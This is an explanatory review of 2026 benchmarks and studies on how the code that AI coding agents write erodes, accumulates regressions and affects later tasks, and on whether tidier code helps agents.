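Human projects also tend to become more verbose, and about half become more eroded, so agents' code differs from human code more in how bad it is than in how it changes over time. At the agents' rate, erosion grows by only about 0.12 over an average problem, which has five or six checkpoints. The average erosion gap between agents and people is 0.34, so most of that gap must already exist at the first checkpoint.

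The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote the code. The agents' programs were new and small, while some of the human repositories had up to two million lines. One overgrown main function can hold most of the mass in a small program, but even a badly written feature barely changes any share in a very large one. Each agent checkpoint also adds a substantial feature, while two sampled changes in a human project may be a day or several years apart, so the growth rates in the table don't measure growth over the same amount of work.

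The human sample also includes only maintained projects, not prototypes that people wrote quickly and abandoned. Within the sample, popularity, measured roughly by GitHub stars, made little difference. Projects with under 100 stars averaged 0.33 for erosion, and those with over 10,000 averaged 0.37. But stars don't measure size or age. A fairer test would have people write the same 36 programs from the same specifications, one checkpoint at a time. Orlanski and colleagues did not run that test.

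High scores don't always mean neglect. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Some AI-written code has probably entered the human sample in recent years, but this can't have changed the comparison much. In 321 repositories with enough history before and after January 2024, erosion typically rose by 0.014, less than agents added in one checkpoint.

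### What a better prompt changes

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three OpenAI models one of two longer prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, including oversized functions, unneeded checks and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt has the agent plan its work, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor it.

Both prompts produced much cleaner code. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and GPT 5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28. Both results are below the human average of 0.34, so the claim that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's applies to agents that weren't asked to write clean code. But the prompt names some of the habits that the verbosity score penalises, so part of the improvement in that score may come from agents avoiding those habits.

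The code still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

The wording of the prompts may explain why they help more at the start. An agent writing a new program can follow a rule against oversized functions from the first line. At later checkpoints, it has to fit new features into a structure that wasn't designed for them, and the anti-slop prompt adds an instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages restructuring the code to make room for them. The plan-first prompt calls for refactoring, but the agent still doesn't know what the next checkpoint will require, so it can't tell which parts of the design need to be flexible. Orlanski and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

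The cleaner code was somewhat less correct. The average strict score fell by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and by 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and each checkpoint cost about 12 percent more. Most of the loss came from GPT 5.5, which went from 29 solved checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop prompt. GPT 5.3 Codex lost nothing with that prompt. Strict scores also exaggerate small differences, because one early mistake can count against every later checkpoint. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT 5.4 did slightly better with either prompt. The core pass rate rose by 0.8 points on average with the plan-first prompt. The evidence for a trade-off between clean and correct code is therefore weaker than the evidence that prompts make code cleaner.

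### Sequences of changes to established projects

Other benchmarks start from projects that people designed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, tests agents on 98 milestones, which are pieces of development from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. Deng and colleagues also gave agents each milestone separately, on the developers' own code. Agents scored above 80 percent on separate milestones, but the best score in sequence was 38.03 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6.

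The score combines two numbers. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the ones it broke:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that must keep passing. If an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 62 of the others (1 percent), precision is 18/80 and the score is 0.37. An agent that delivers every feature but makes one mistake in a widely used part of the program can therefore score 38 percent.

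The results suggest something similar. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady pace, but precision levelled off as regressions built up. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent when it did the milestones separately and 21.1 percent when it did them in sequence. The difficulty of the milestones can't explain the gap, since the same agents could do the same work on the developers' code. But part of the gap could come from the length of the agent's session. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent worked from one milestone to the next in the same session, while its harness compressed the history to fit the context window.

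*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used longer stretches of history, on average 233 days and 71 saved changes. In each of its 100 tasks, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them. The pair repeat this for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed, and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half.

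Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and resort to trial and error on the rest, which would produce the same pattern even if the code did not get worse. They also forbade both agents to run tests, so these regression rates apply to agents that could not check their own work.

On tasks that the agents solved, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers'. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, a formula that takes complexity into account. The agents' changes were also shorter than the developers'. The programmer's instructions allowed only necessary changes, and an agent that obeys them won't reorganise anything, so this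 result may not conflict with the verbosity that Orlanski and colleagues found.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at duplication more closely, testing four models in two harnesses on 75 chains of five tasks on Python libraries. Each task began in a fresh session and had a reference solution that called functions from the library and from the agent's earlier work. Of their own earlier functions that the reference solution called, agents reused 83.9 percent at the second task and 69.1 percent at the fifth. The instructions listed these functions and encouraged reuse, and the agents had nearly always opened their code, so the agents must have known about them.

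Ma and colleagues also report that the share of chains containing rewritten logic rose from 13.8 percent after one task to 50.8 percent after five. This share is cumulative, so a chain with one duplicate is still counted after every later task. If every task carried the same 13.8 percent risk, 52 percent of chains would contain a duplicate after five tasks (1 − 0.862⁵ = 0.52). Duplicates do accumulate in the code, but these figures don't show that agents become more likely to create them. The falling rate of reuse is better evidence that their behaviour changes.

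In the largest of these benchmarks, from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models worked through 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request went to a fresh session. The agents completed 51 percent of chains on average, and only 39 percent without failing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. Yet they completed about 95 percent of requests given one at a time. If each request carried a constant 5 percent risk of failure, only 36 percent of 20-request chains would finish without a mistake (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Long sequences can therefore fail often even if the code never becomes harder to work with.

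### Newer models succeed more often, but their code is not reliably cleaner

Newer models are better at completing a sequence. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2 percent of chains, compared with 61.6 percent for Opus 5, released in July, and 66.7 percent for Opus 5.5, released in September. Chen and colleagues likewise found that every newer model outperformed its predecessors from the same company.

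The trend in code quality is less consistent. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, had added several late-2026 models by November of that year. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | High | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
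| GPT 5.4 | High | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
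| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

OpenAI's models wrote steadily less eroded code from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5. The next releases reversed much of that gain, although GPT 6 Astra's verbosity is close to the human average. Anthropic's models got slightly worse from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 did better than those earlier models at extra high effort, but at medium effort its code was as eroded as Opus 4.5's.

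The effort setting made as much difference as several model releases. With extra high effort, Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but each checkpoint cost about four times as much, and the model solved 25 checkpoints instead of 28. The leaderboard also doesn't list the prompt used for each run, and a prompt alone can halve erosion. Its verbosity scores need particular caution because at least one contradicts Snorkel AI's definition. Verbosity is supposed to include every line that matches a needless pattern, but the page lists GPT 5.5 at 0.89 for those lines alone and 0.32 for verbosity overall.

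None of the 34 runs on the leaderboard had a strict score above 16.3 percent. So far, agents have made large gains on established projects but only small gains on programs they design themselves.

### Does worse code cause the failures?

In SlopCodeBench, the code got worse while the pass rate fell and the cost rose. The worsening code may not have caused the other two changes, because the programs were also getting longer and the specifications were piling up. An appendix by Orlanski and colleagues gives reason to doubt that erosion was responsible. A program's erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next (−0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Changing the complexity cutoff to 8 or 12 gave similar results.

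Erosion could still be harmful despite the weak correlation. Most of the agents' programs were heavily eroded, leaving few clean ones for comparison, and any harm might take more than a few checkpoints to appear. Still, these results do not support the claim that erosion made agents fail. The higher cost could mostly reflect how much code each new session had to read.

Ma and colleagues found something similar when they varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work. Giving it a short list of existing functions and encouraging it to use them raised reuse to 67.8 percent, from 30 percent with no information. Supplying the full source code made no difference to reuse. By the last task, 69.3 percent of chains contained rewritten logic with the list and 94.7 percent with the full source. The share of tests passed stayed between 70 and 72 percent in all three conditions,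 so over five tasks, large differences in duplication had no visible effect on whether the next change worked.

Broken behaviour has a much clearer effect. Deng and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's regressions through later milestones and found that about 57 percent of the resulting failures began with faulty logic in the right place. Failures inherited from earlier work made up a growing share as the projects went on. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request was about twice as likely to fail if an earlier mistake was still in the code. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder anyway, so the researchers also had agents attempt the same requests on the developers' code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower.

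Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether fixing a mistake prevented the harm it did to later work. After a failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. When the repair succeeded, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had passed all along. Agent-written code that passed its tests was also nearly as good a base for further work as the developers' code. They therefore attribute the low completion rates to unnoticed mistakes rather than to worse code. However, their projects began with a design that people had chosen, and many were small. The result is weaker evidence about programs such as the code-search tool, in which all later work has to build on the agent's own first design.

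## Is agent-written code a worse starting point than human-written code?

In 2026, several teams compared agent-written and human-written code as starting points by having the same agent attempt the same task on each and running the same tests on the results. Two of the teams also looked closely at the causes. Both found that agents solve about five fewer tasks per hundred when they start from agent-written code, but they disagree about whether agents still do worse when that code passes its tests.

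### Replacing a few functions in a human project

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, covering ten programming languages. Their method, CodeThread, turns each task into two linked ones:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the issue concerns, but keep the functions' names and parameters.
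2. A language model describes what each function should do, and an agent writes new bodies from the description.
3. The researchers run the benchmark's tests. The agent's functions must pass every test that the developers' functions passed. They must also fail the tests for the issue, which nobody has asked the agent to solve yet.
4. The same model then tries to solve the original issue twice, once with its own functions in place and once with the developers'.

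The third step ensures that the two versions do the same job, as far as the tests can detect. Only about half of the tasks passed this step with GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, the two models with publicly available weights. To compare all four models fairly, Patel and colleagues used the 406 tasks that passed with every model. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost by starting from its own functions.

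| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Models did worse on agent-written functions in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the differences mean little because they come from so few tasks. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench comes from one task, while GLM's loss of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro comes from 34. Across all 406 tasks, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer with their own functions than with human-written ones, GLM solved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number. The average loss was 5.5 points, with the largest loss on refactoring tasks (8.2 points) and the smallest on bug fixes (4.1).

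Patel and colleagues ran each task only once on each version, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even if the code is identical. They had about 2,500 pairs of runs, including tasks that only some of the models had completed. In 454 of these pairs, the model solved the task on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded on the human-written version in 292 of the 454 (64.3 percent) and on the agent-written version in 162. Chance alone would have produced a roughly even split.

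### Small differences in what the code does

To find out what decided the split outcomes, Patel and colleagues compared the structure of the two versions. They also looked for behavioural drift, which existing tests do not catch, and especially for changes in how functions check their input or handle errors. A language model compared each agent-written function with the developers' version and sorted the differences into ten categories. A human auditor reviewed a sample of 50 labels on whether input or error handling had changed and confirmed 48.

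They then fitted a logistic regression to the 405 split outcomes with complete data to estimate how much each property of a case changes the odds that human code wins. An odds ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference.

The complexity and length of the inherited functions did not help predict the winner. The odds ratios for the four measures, including cyclomatic complexity, were between 0.92 and 1.03. The odds ratio for changed input or error handling was 1.83 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). If human code would otherwise have 60 percent of the wins, this kind of drift would raise its share to 73 percent. When Patel and colleagues had a second language model label the drift, the ratio was 1.70.

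Human code was also more likely to win when the successor wrote a longer edit on the agent's version than on the developers' (odds ratio 1.88). But the longer edit may be a sign that the successor was struggling rather than a reason it failed.

One of their cases of drift comes from a C function that moves part of a database's data between servers. In simplified form, with invented names for the helper functions, the difference looks like this:

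```c
/* developers' version */
if (!send_command(target, slot, &err))
    return 0;

/* agent's version */
if (!send_command(target, slot, &err)) {
    if (!has_known_keyword(err))
        return 0;
    printf("%s\n", err);
}
```

In the developers' version, any failed command makes the function return 0, which signals to the calling code that the move failed. In the agent's version, the function prints certain error messages and continues as if the command had worked. Both versions passed the existing tests. The successor then worked on the issue without changing this part, and the follow-up test failed. In another case, the developers' Python function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's function accepted it and built a result. In a third, an agent added a "disabled" property to a menu option, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. All nine follow-up tests failed.

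Successors rarely removed such differences. Patel and colleagues examined 262 human-code wins in which the agent's functions differed from the developers' by more than style. In 86 percent of them, the differences were still fully present after the successor's edit. The language model that judged the failures attributed 54 of the 262 (20.6 percent) to these differences. Without those 54, human code would still lead by 238 to 162. The differences do make later tasks fail, but most of the gap has another cause, which Patel and colleagues could not identify.

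Agent patches that count as correct often behave differently from the developers' patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generated extra tests to compare the two and found that 29.6 percent of accepted patches from three older agent systems behaved differently. They inspected a sample of these and judged 28.6 percent of the sample to be certainly wrong. The rest may do no harm unless a later task depends on the exact behaviour of the developers' patches.

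*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of this in the web framework Django. A fix to the function that makes text safe to display also required a change to the code that turns web addresses into links. The benchmark's tests checked only the first function, so a patch that left out the second change still passed.

### Three tasks in a row

Pan and colleagues used sequences of changes to find out whether the loss comes from poorly designed code or from inherited test failures. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes, each with three tasks in their original order, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change was 17 lines in a single file.

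An agent attempts the first task, then attempts the second task twice, once starting from the developers' version of the first change and once from its own. It also attempts the third task twice, once starting from the developers' first two changes and once from its own. Each attempt is a fresh session, and the agent never sees the tests. Before the experiment, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes and kept only episodes in which the tests of earlier tasks still passed after each step, apart from a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test failed on the agent's own code, the agent must therefore have caused the failure.

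The experiment covered five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Both runs started the first task from identical code, so a difference in their success rates there would reflect chance. The difference was 1.8 points, in the opposite direction from the later losses.

On the later tasks, agents solved about 46 percent when they started from the developers' code and about 40 percent when they started from their own, a difference of 5.6 points. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The average gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, where the agent was building on two of its own changes.

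Pan and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a task as solved only if the tests of all earlier tasks pass too. By this score, success fell from 33.6 percent on the developers' code to 19.6 percent on the agents' own, a loss of 14.0 points. On the developers' code, the stricter score lowered success from 46 to 33.6 percent, which means that in about a quarter of the tasks they solved there, agents broke something from an earlier task that had been working when they started.

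When an agent solved a task from both starting points, it typically used only about 3 percent more tokens on its own code. (Cleaner code can reduce the work an agent does without changing whether it succeeds, according to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).)

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss on 304 bugs in 100 short sequences. Seven models solved 58.9 percent of the bugs on average when the developers had fixed the earlier ones, but only 36.5 percent when the agents had. The gap can't be due to later bugs being harder, because with the developers' earlier fixes in place, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2 percent of first bugs and 75.9 percent of third bugs. On its own code, it solved 28.2 percent of third bugs. *ChainSWE* separates a task's difficulty from the effect of the inherited code by also testing models on the developers' fixes, although Pan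 and colleagues write that benchmarks like it cannot.

The way Jin and colleagues chose and scored the bugs probably widened the gap. They selected sequences in which the fixes touched the same files, functions or classes, and kept only those in which another model could solve more than half of the bugs from the developers' code. They also counted a bug as solved only if the tests that passed on the developers' code still passed, and some of those tests may check an earlier fix that the agent got wrong. Letting the agent keep its full conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference (36.9 percent), so the problem seems to have been the code rather than what the agent had forgotten.

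### Nearly all the loss follows earlier failures

Pan and colleagues next split the later tasks by whether the agent's own code was already failing a test from an earlier task when the agent started. It was in 1,349 of 1,996 cases (68 percent). The first three columns of percentages and differences in this table use the stricter score.

| Agent's own starting code | Tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from own code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
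|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |

Weighting the two differences by the number of tasks gives the overall loss, apart from a small rounding error:

$$\frac{1349 \times (-21.9) + 647 \times 2.3}{1996} \approx -14.1$$

The whole gap on the stricter score therefore comes from tasks that started with failing tests. When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, agents did slightly better on their own code than on the developers', though the difference could be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of test failures, and that agent-written code is as good a starting point as the developers' if it passes its earlier tests.

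Part of the 21.9-point difference follows from how the stricter score is defined, since a successor that inherits a failing test can succeed only by repairing it. The last column avoids this problem by counting only the tests for the new task. Tasks that started with failing tests still account for about 92 percent of the total loss there. The evidence that inheriting passing code does no harm is weaker. The confidence interval around the 1.4-point loss runs from a 4.0-point loss to a 1.1-point gain, so a modest disadvantage remains possible.

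### Unfinished work, easy tasks and hidden tests

About 380 of the inherited test failures, or 28 percent, come from missing work rather than broken code. The agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so its next session started without a feature that the developers' version had. These cases provide little evidence about the quality of agent-written code. A team would notice if an agent handed in nothing, and would probably not go on to the next task.

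But they don't explain the whole effect. In another 38 percent of the failures, the inherited code ran but gave wrong results. After these failures, agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often from their own code, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.7. Jin and colleagues also found that agents usually harmed later work by doing too little. Where they could trace a later failure to one shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one sequence from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the issue, and a later test failed because of the missing changes.

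Agents also break finished work. Cuadron and Gupta found 1,251 cases in which an agent working on a request broke tests that had to keep passing. In 1,111 of them, the tests belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken work from an earlier session.

Another concern is that agents leave passing code mainly after easy tasks. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved 54.3 percent of the tasks in the group with passing code, but only 23.7 percent in the group with failures. This difference in difficulty cannot by itself explain why agents did about as well from agent code as from human code, because Pan and colleagues compared the two starting points on the same tasks. But an agent has few chances to make a bad design decision in an easy change of a few lines, so the study provides much less evidence about hard changes that pass their tests but leave an awkward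 structure behind.

Project size matters for the same reason. An agent can read all 1,744 lines of the median project in one session, so it can find badly placed code fairly easily. In a program of a million lines, it has to rely on names and structure to decide what to read.

Hiding the tests probably made inherited failures more common than they would be in practice. Agents could not rerun the tests from earlier tasks, which most teams would keep in the repository. With those tests, the agents might have repaired some failures before they harmed later work, as in Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment.

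Giving agents better access to tests doesn't always make them solve more tasks. *TDAD* (2026) tried to reduce regressions by showing an agent which tests its change might affect. The agent became more cautious, and the share of empty patches rose from 14 to 26 percent. It solved 29 percent of the tasks, down from 31. In the longer sequences that Deng and colleagues studied, agents that kept editing the same files without running tests had the lowest scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran tests unusually often, also scored poorly.

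Rerunning old tests also requires that someone wrote them. For 108 of the 300 tasks in SWE-Maintain, the developers had added no tests with their change, or none that could distinguish a correct version from the old code, so Pan and colleagues had to write their own. A team with similar habits would have no useful test to rerun for about a third of its changes.

Newer models may leave fewer failures behind. *TensorBench* (2026) reports that 27.1 percent of Claude 4.6's patches broke at least one existing test, compared with 16.1 percent for Claude 4.7. For OpenAI's Codex models, the rate rose from 28.1 percent with version 5.3 to 36.7 percent with 5.4, then fell to 23.6 percent with 5.5.

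### Why the studies disagree about code that passes its tests

Every agent-written function in CodeThread had passed the existing tests, yet starting from these functions lowered agents' scores by about five points. In SWE-Maintain, starting from passing code did not measurably lower their scores. CodeThread's score requires existing tests to keep passing, so it is most comparable to Pan and colleagues' stricter score, on which agents gained 2.3 points (confidence interval −0.9 to +5.5). That interval excludes a five-point loss. Cuadron and Gupta also found little disadvantage in starting from passing code.

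The studies chose which code to compare in different ways. Patel and colleagues removed any task in which the agent's new functions already solved the issue. This was necessary to keep the two steps separate, but it also removed cases in which the agent's code was better than the developers'. Their sample description comes from a task in the astronomy library Astropy, where the original bug was a line that filled part of a matrix with ones instead of copying in existing values. The description tells the agent to copy in the values, so an agent that followed it would fix the bug without knowing about it, and the task would be removed. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that earlier changes had already solved, but these were only ten of the 647, and the result hardly changed.

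The tests also differed. Reviewers of SWE-Maintain checked that each hidden test corresponded to something in the task's instructions. Patel and colleagues used the benchmarks' existing tests unchanged, and developers had written most of these for their own code. An agent's function can fail a follow-up test that checks for a particular type of error, even if a different error would have been reasonable. Issue reports also often quote messages or lines from the original code, which makes them easier to match to the developers' version. Some of CodeThread's gap may therefore exist because the agent's code differed from the code that the tests and issue reports were written for, not because it was harder to maintain. But a successor on a real project can face the same difficulty, because other programs and users may also depend on the original behaviour.

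Drift also had more opportunity to cause problems in CodeThread, where the follow-up issue always concerned the functions that the agent had just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier changes. However, working on the same functions seemed to help in Pan and colleagues' study. When an agent's earlier change had affected functions that the next task needed to modify, the agent was more likely to solve a task that it had failed when starting from the developers' code. It also tended to use fewer tokens. The analysis was exploratory and included only 53 such successes, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on overlap as the explanation.

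Project size and the choice of models probably contributed as well. Three of CodeThread's four models had their largest loss, or close to it, on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from professional projects and often require changes to several files. CodeThread's models were older than those in SWE-Maintain, though one of them, GPT-5, lost nothing overall. Neither study varied project size or model age on its own, so how much each contributed is unknown. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

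The two studies agree on structure. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of each agent's change, including its length, its complexity and how much other code depended on it. None of them predicted when an agent would fail starting from its own passing code but succeed starting from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Simpler changes were, however, associated with more cases in which an agent succeeded only from its own code, which suggests that structure may matter a little.

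People had already designed the projects in both experiments, unlike the programs in SlopCodeBench, so the structure of the agents' code had few chances to affect the results. In CodeThread, people had even chosen the names and parameters of the functions that agents filled in. The successor in both experiments was always the same model as its predecessor, so neither tested how a different model or a person would continue the work.

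## Does tidier code help the next agent?

Differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes) take to resolve, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). But repositories differ in their maintainers, tests and subject matter as well as in tidiness, so the best test of tidiness compares tidy and untidy versions of one program that do the same thing.

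Much of this research comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Like CodeScene, SonarSource sells tools that measure code quality.

### The same program, tidy and messy

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* reports the most controlled experiment so far. Priyansh Trivedi and Olivier Schmitt, who work for SonarSource, made six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and external behaviour, but one had far more of the problems that SonarQube, the company's code analyser, flags.

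For three of the pairs, agents started with tidy private projects at SonarSource and made the code worse. One agent got the program to build and pass its tests, and another noted which folders were worth degrading. A third then merged helper functions into the code that called them, duplicated logic and added dead code. The result was meant to look like the work of a team without code review, not like sabotage. For the other three pairs, agents started with messier public projects and fixed the problems SonarQube listed. In both cases, the agents reran the tests as they worked to check that the program still behaved the same.

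Degrading one private project raised its flagged problems from 94 to 2,825, and cleaning the public project ckan lowered its count from 3,632 to 1,006. But cleaning changed the structure of the code much less than degrading did. SonarQube also measures cognitive complexity, or how hard code is to follow. Cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5 to 9 percent in the cleaned projects but rose more than sixfold in one degraded project.

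Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks. Most involved the parts of the program where the two versions differed most, and six were controls involving parts that were identical. In one task, the agent had to change a system that launches computing jobs so that it recorded the stage at which each failed launch went wrong. The instructions never named a file or function, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

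The agent passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests on the tidy versions and 92.1 percent on the messy ones, so tidiness made no measurable difference to success. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, and harder tasks might have shown a difference. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't check whether the agent broke the projects' existing tests, so we can't tell from their result whether tidier code prevents regressions, which caused much of the damage in the longer sequences that Cuadron and Gupta studied.

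The agent did less work on the tidy versions. It used 7.1 percent fewer input tokens, which include everything it reads, and 8.5 percent fewer output tokens. It also made 34 percent fewer returns to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret these returns as a sign that the agent was unsure about its earlier edit.

### Why the savings varied

Most of the saving came from tasks that required changes in two or more modules. On these tasks, the agent used 10.7 percent fewer input tokens with the tidy version and returned to edited files about half as often. On tasks concentrated in one complicated function or class, it used 1.8 percent more input tokens with the tidy version. Splitting a complicated function spreads its logic over more places, and the agent opened 11 percent more files.

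Two cases show when splitting code into smaller functions helps. One task changed how the Java library BCEL prints compiled code. In the messy version, two functions each had a list of cases several hundred lines long. In the tidy version, the two functions were short and each called about ten named helpers. The files were no smaller, but the agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35 percent fewer input tokens. The other task was in the job-launching system, where the clean-up added helpers around the main launch logic but left that logic as it was. The agent used 8 percent more input tokens on the tidy version because it had more functions to read and the important code was no easier to find.

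Names probably matter for the same reason. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment by Le and colleagues (2025), who replaced the names in a set of classes with uninformative ones without changing what the code did. GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising the code fell from 87.3 to 58.7 percent.

The average saving in input tokens is less certain than it looks. When the agent repeated a task ten times on the same code, the run that used the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. Of the 27 tasks that weren't controls, 16 took fewer input tokens on the tidy version and 11 took more. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to tidy code about 22 percent of the time. On the control tasks, where the relevant code was identical in both versions, input tokens still differed by 3.8 percent, about half the size of the overall effect.

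Comments could also have distorted the comparison, because the tidy version of one project had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messy one. The agent initially used 1.2 percent more input tokens on that project's tidy version, but it used 18 percent fewer after Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments. Part of the change came from the agent reading shorter files, but a 13 percent saving remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Extra comments therefore don't explain the savings on tidy code.

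### CodeHealth and whether edits work

CodeHealth is CodeScene's quality score for a source file, from 1 to 10. The company's software searches the file for "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard for people to understand, such as deeply nested conditions, duplicated logic and functions with too many arguments. The more smells it finds and the worse they are, the lower the score. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or more.

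Borg and colleagues tested whether models make fewer mistakes on healthy code. They took 5,000 short Python programs that people had written for programming competitions, asked models to refactor them, and ran the competitions' tests on the results. The table shows how often a refactoring broke the program. The two Claude systems worked on a sample of 1,000 programs.

| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code |
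|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM 4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

All five smaller models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the difference could be due to chance, but they were tested on fewer programs, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Claude Code's break rate was low partly because it attempted little, mostly renaming variables and tidying the formatting. Most of its successful refactorings left the CodeHealth score unchanged.

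Unlike the SonarSource pairs, the healthy and unhealthy programs solved different problems. A difficult problem could make code both convoluted and easy to break, even if the convoluted style did no harm. CodeHealth was also a poor guide to individual cases. Even when Borg and colleagues combined it with program length and a measure of how predictable the code was to each model, they could predict which refactorings would fail only barely better than by guessing.

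The same experiment weakens the argument that people and models struggle with the same code. Borg and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a file's CodeHealth and how uncertain the models were, on average, about its text. People and models may still struggle with the same short passages, which an average over a whole file could hide.

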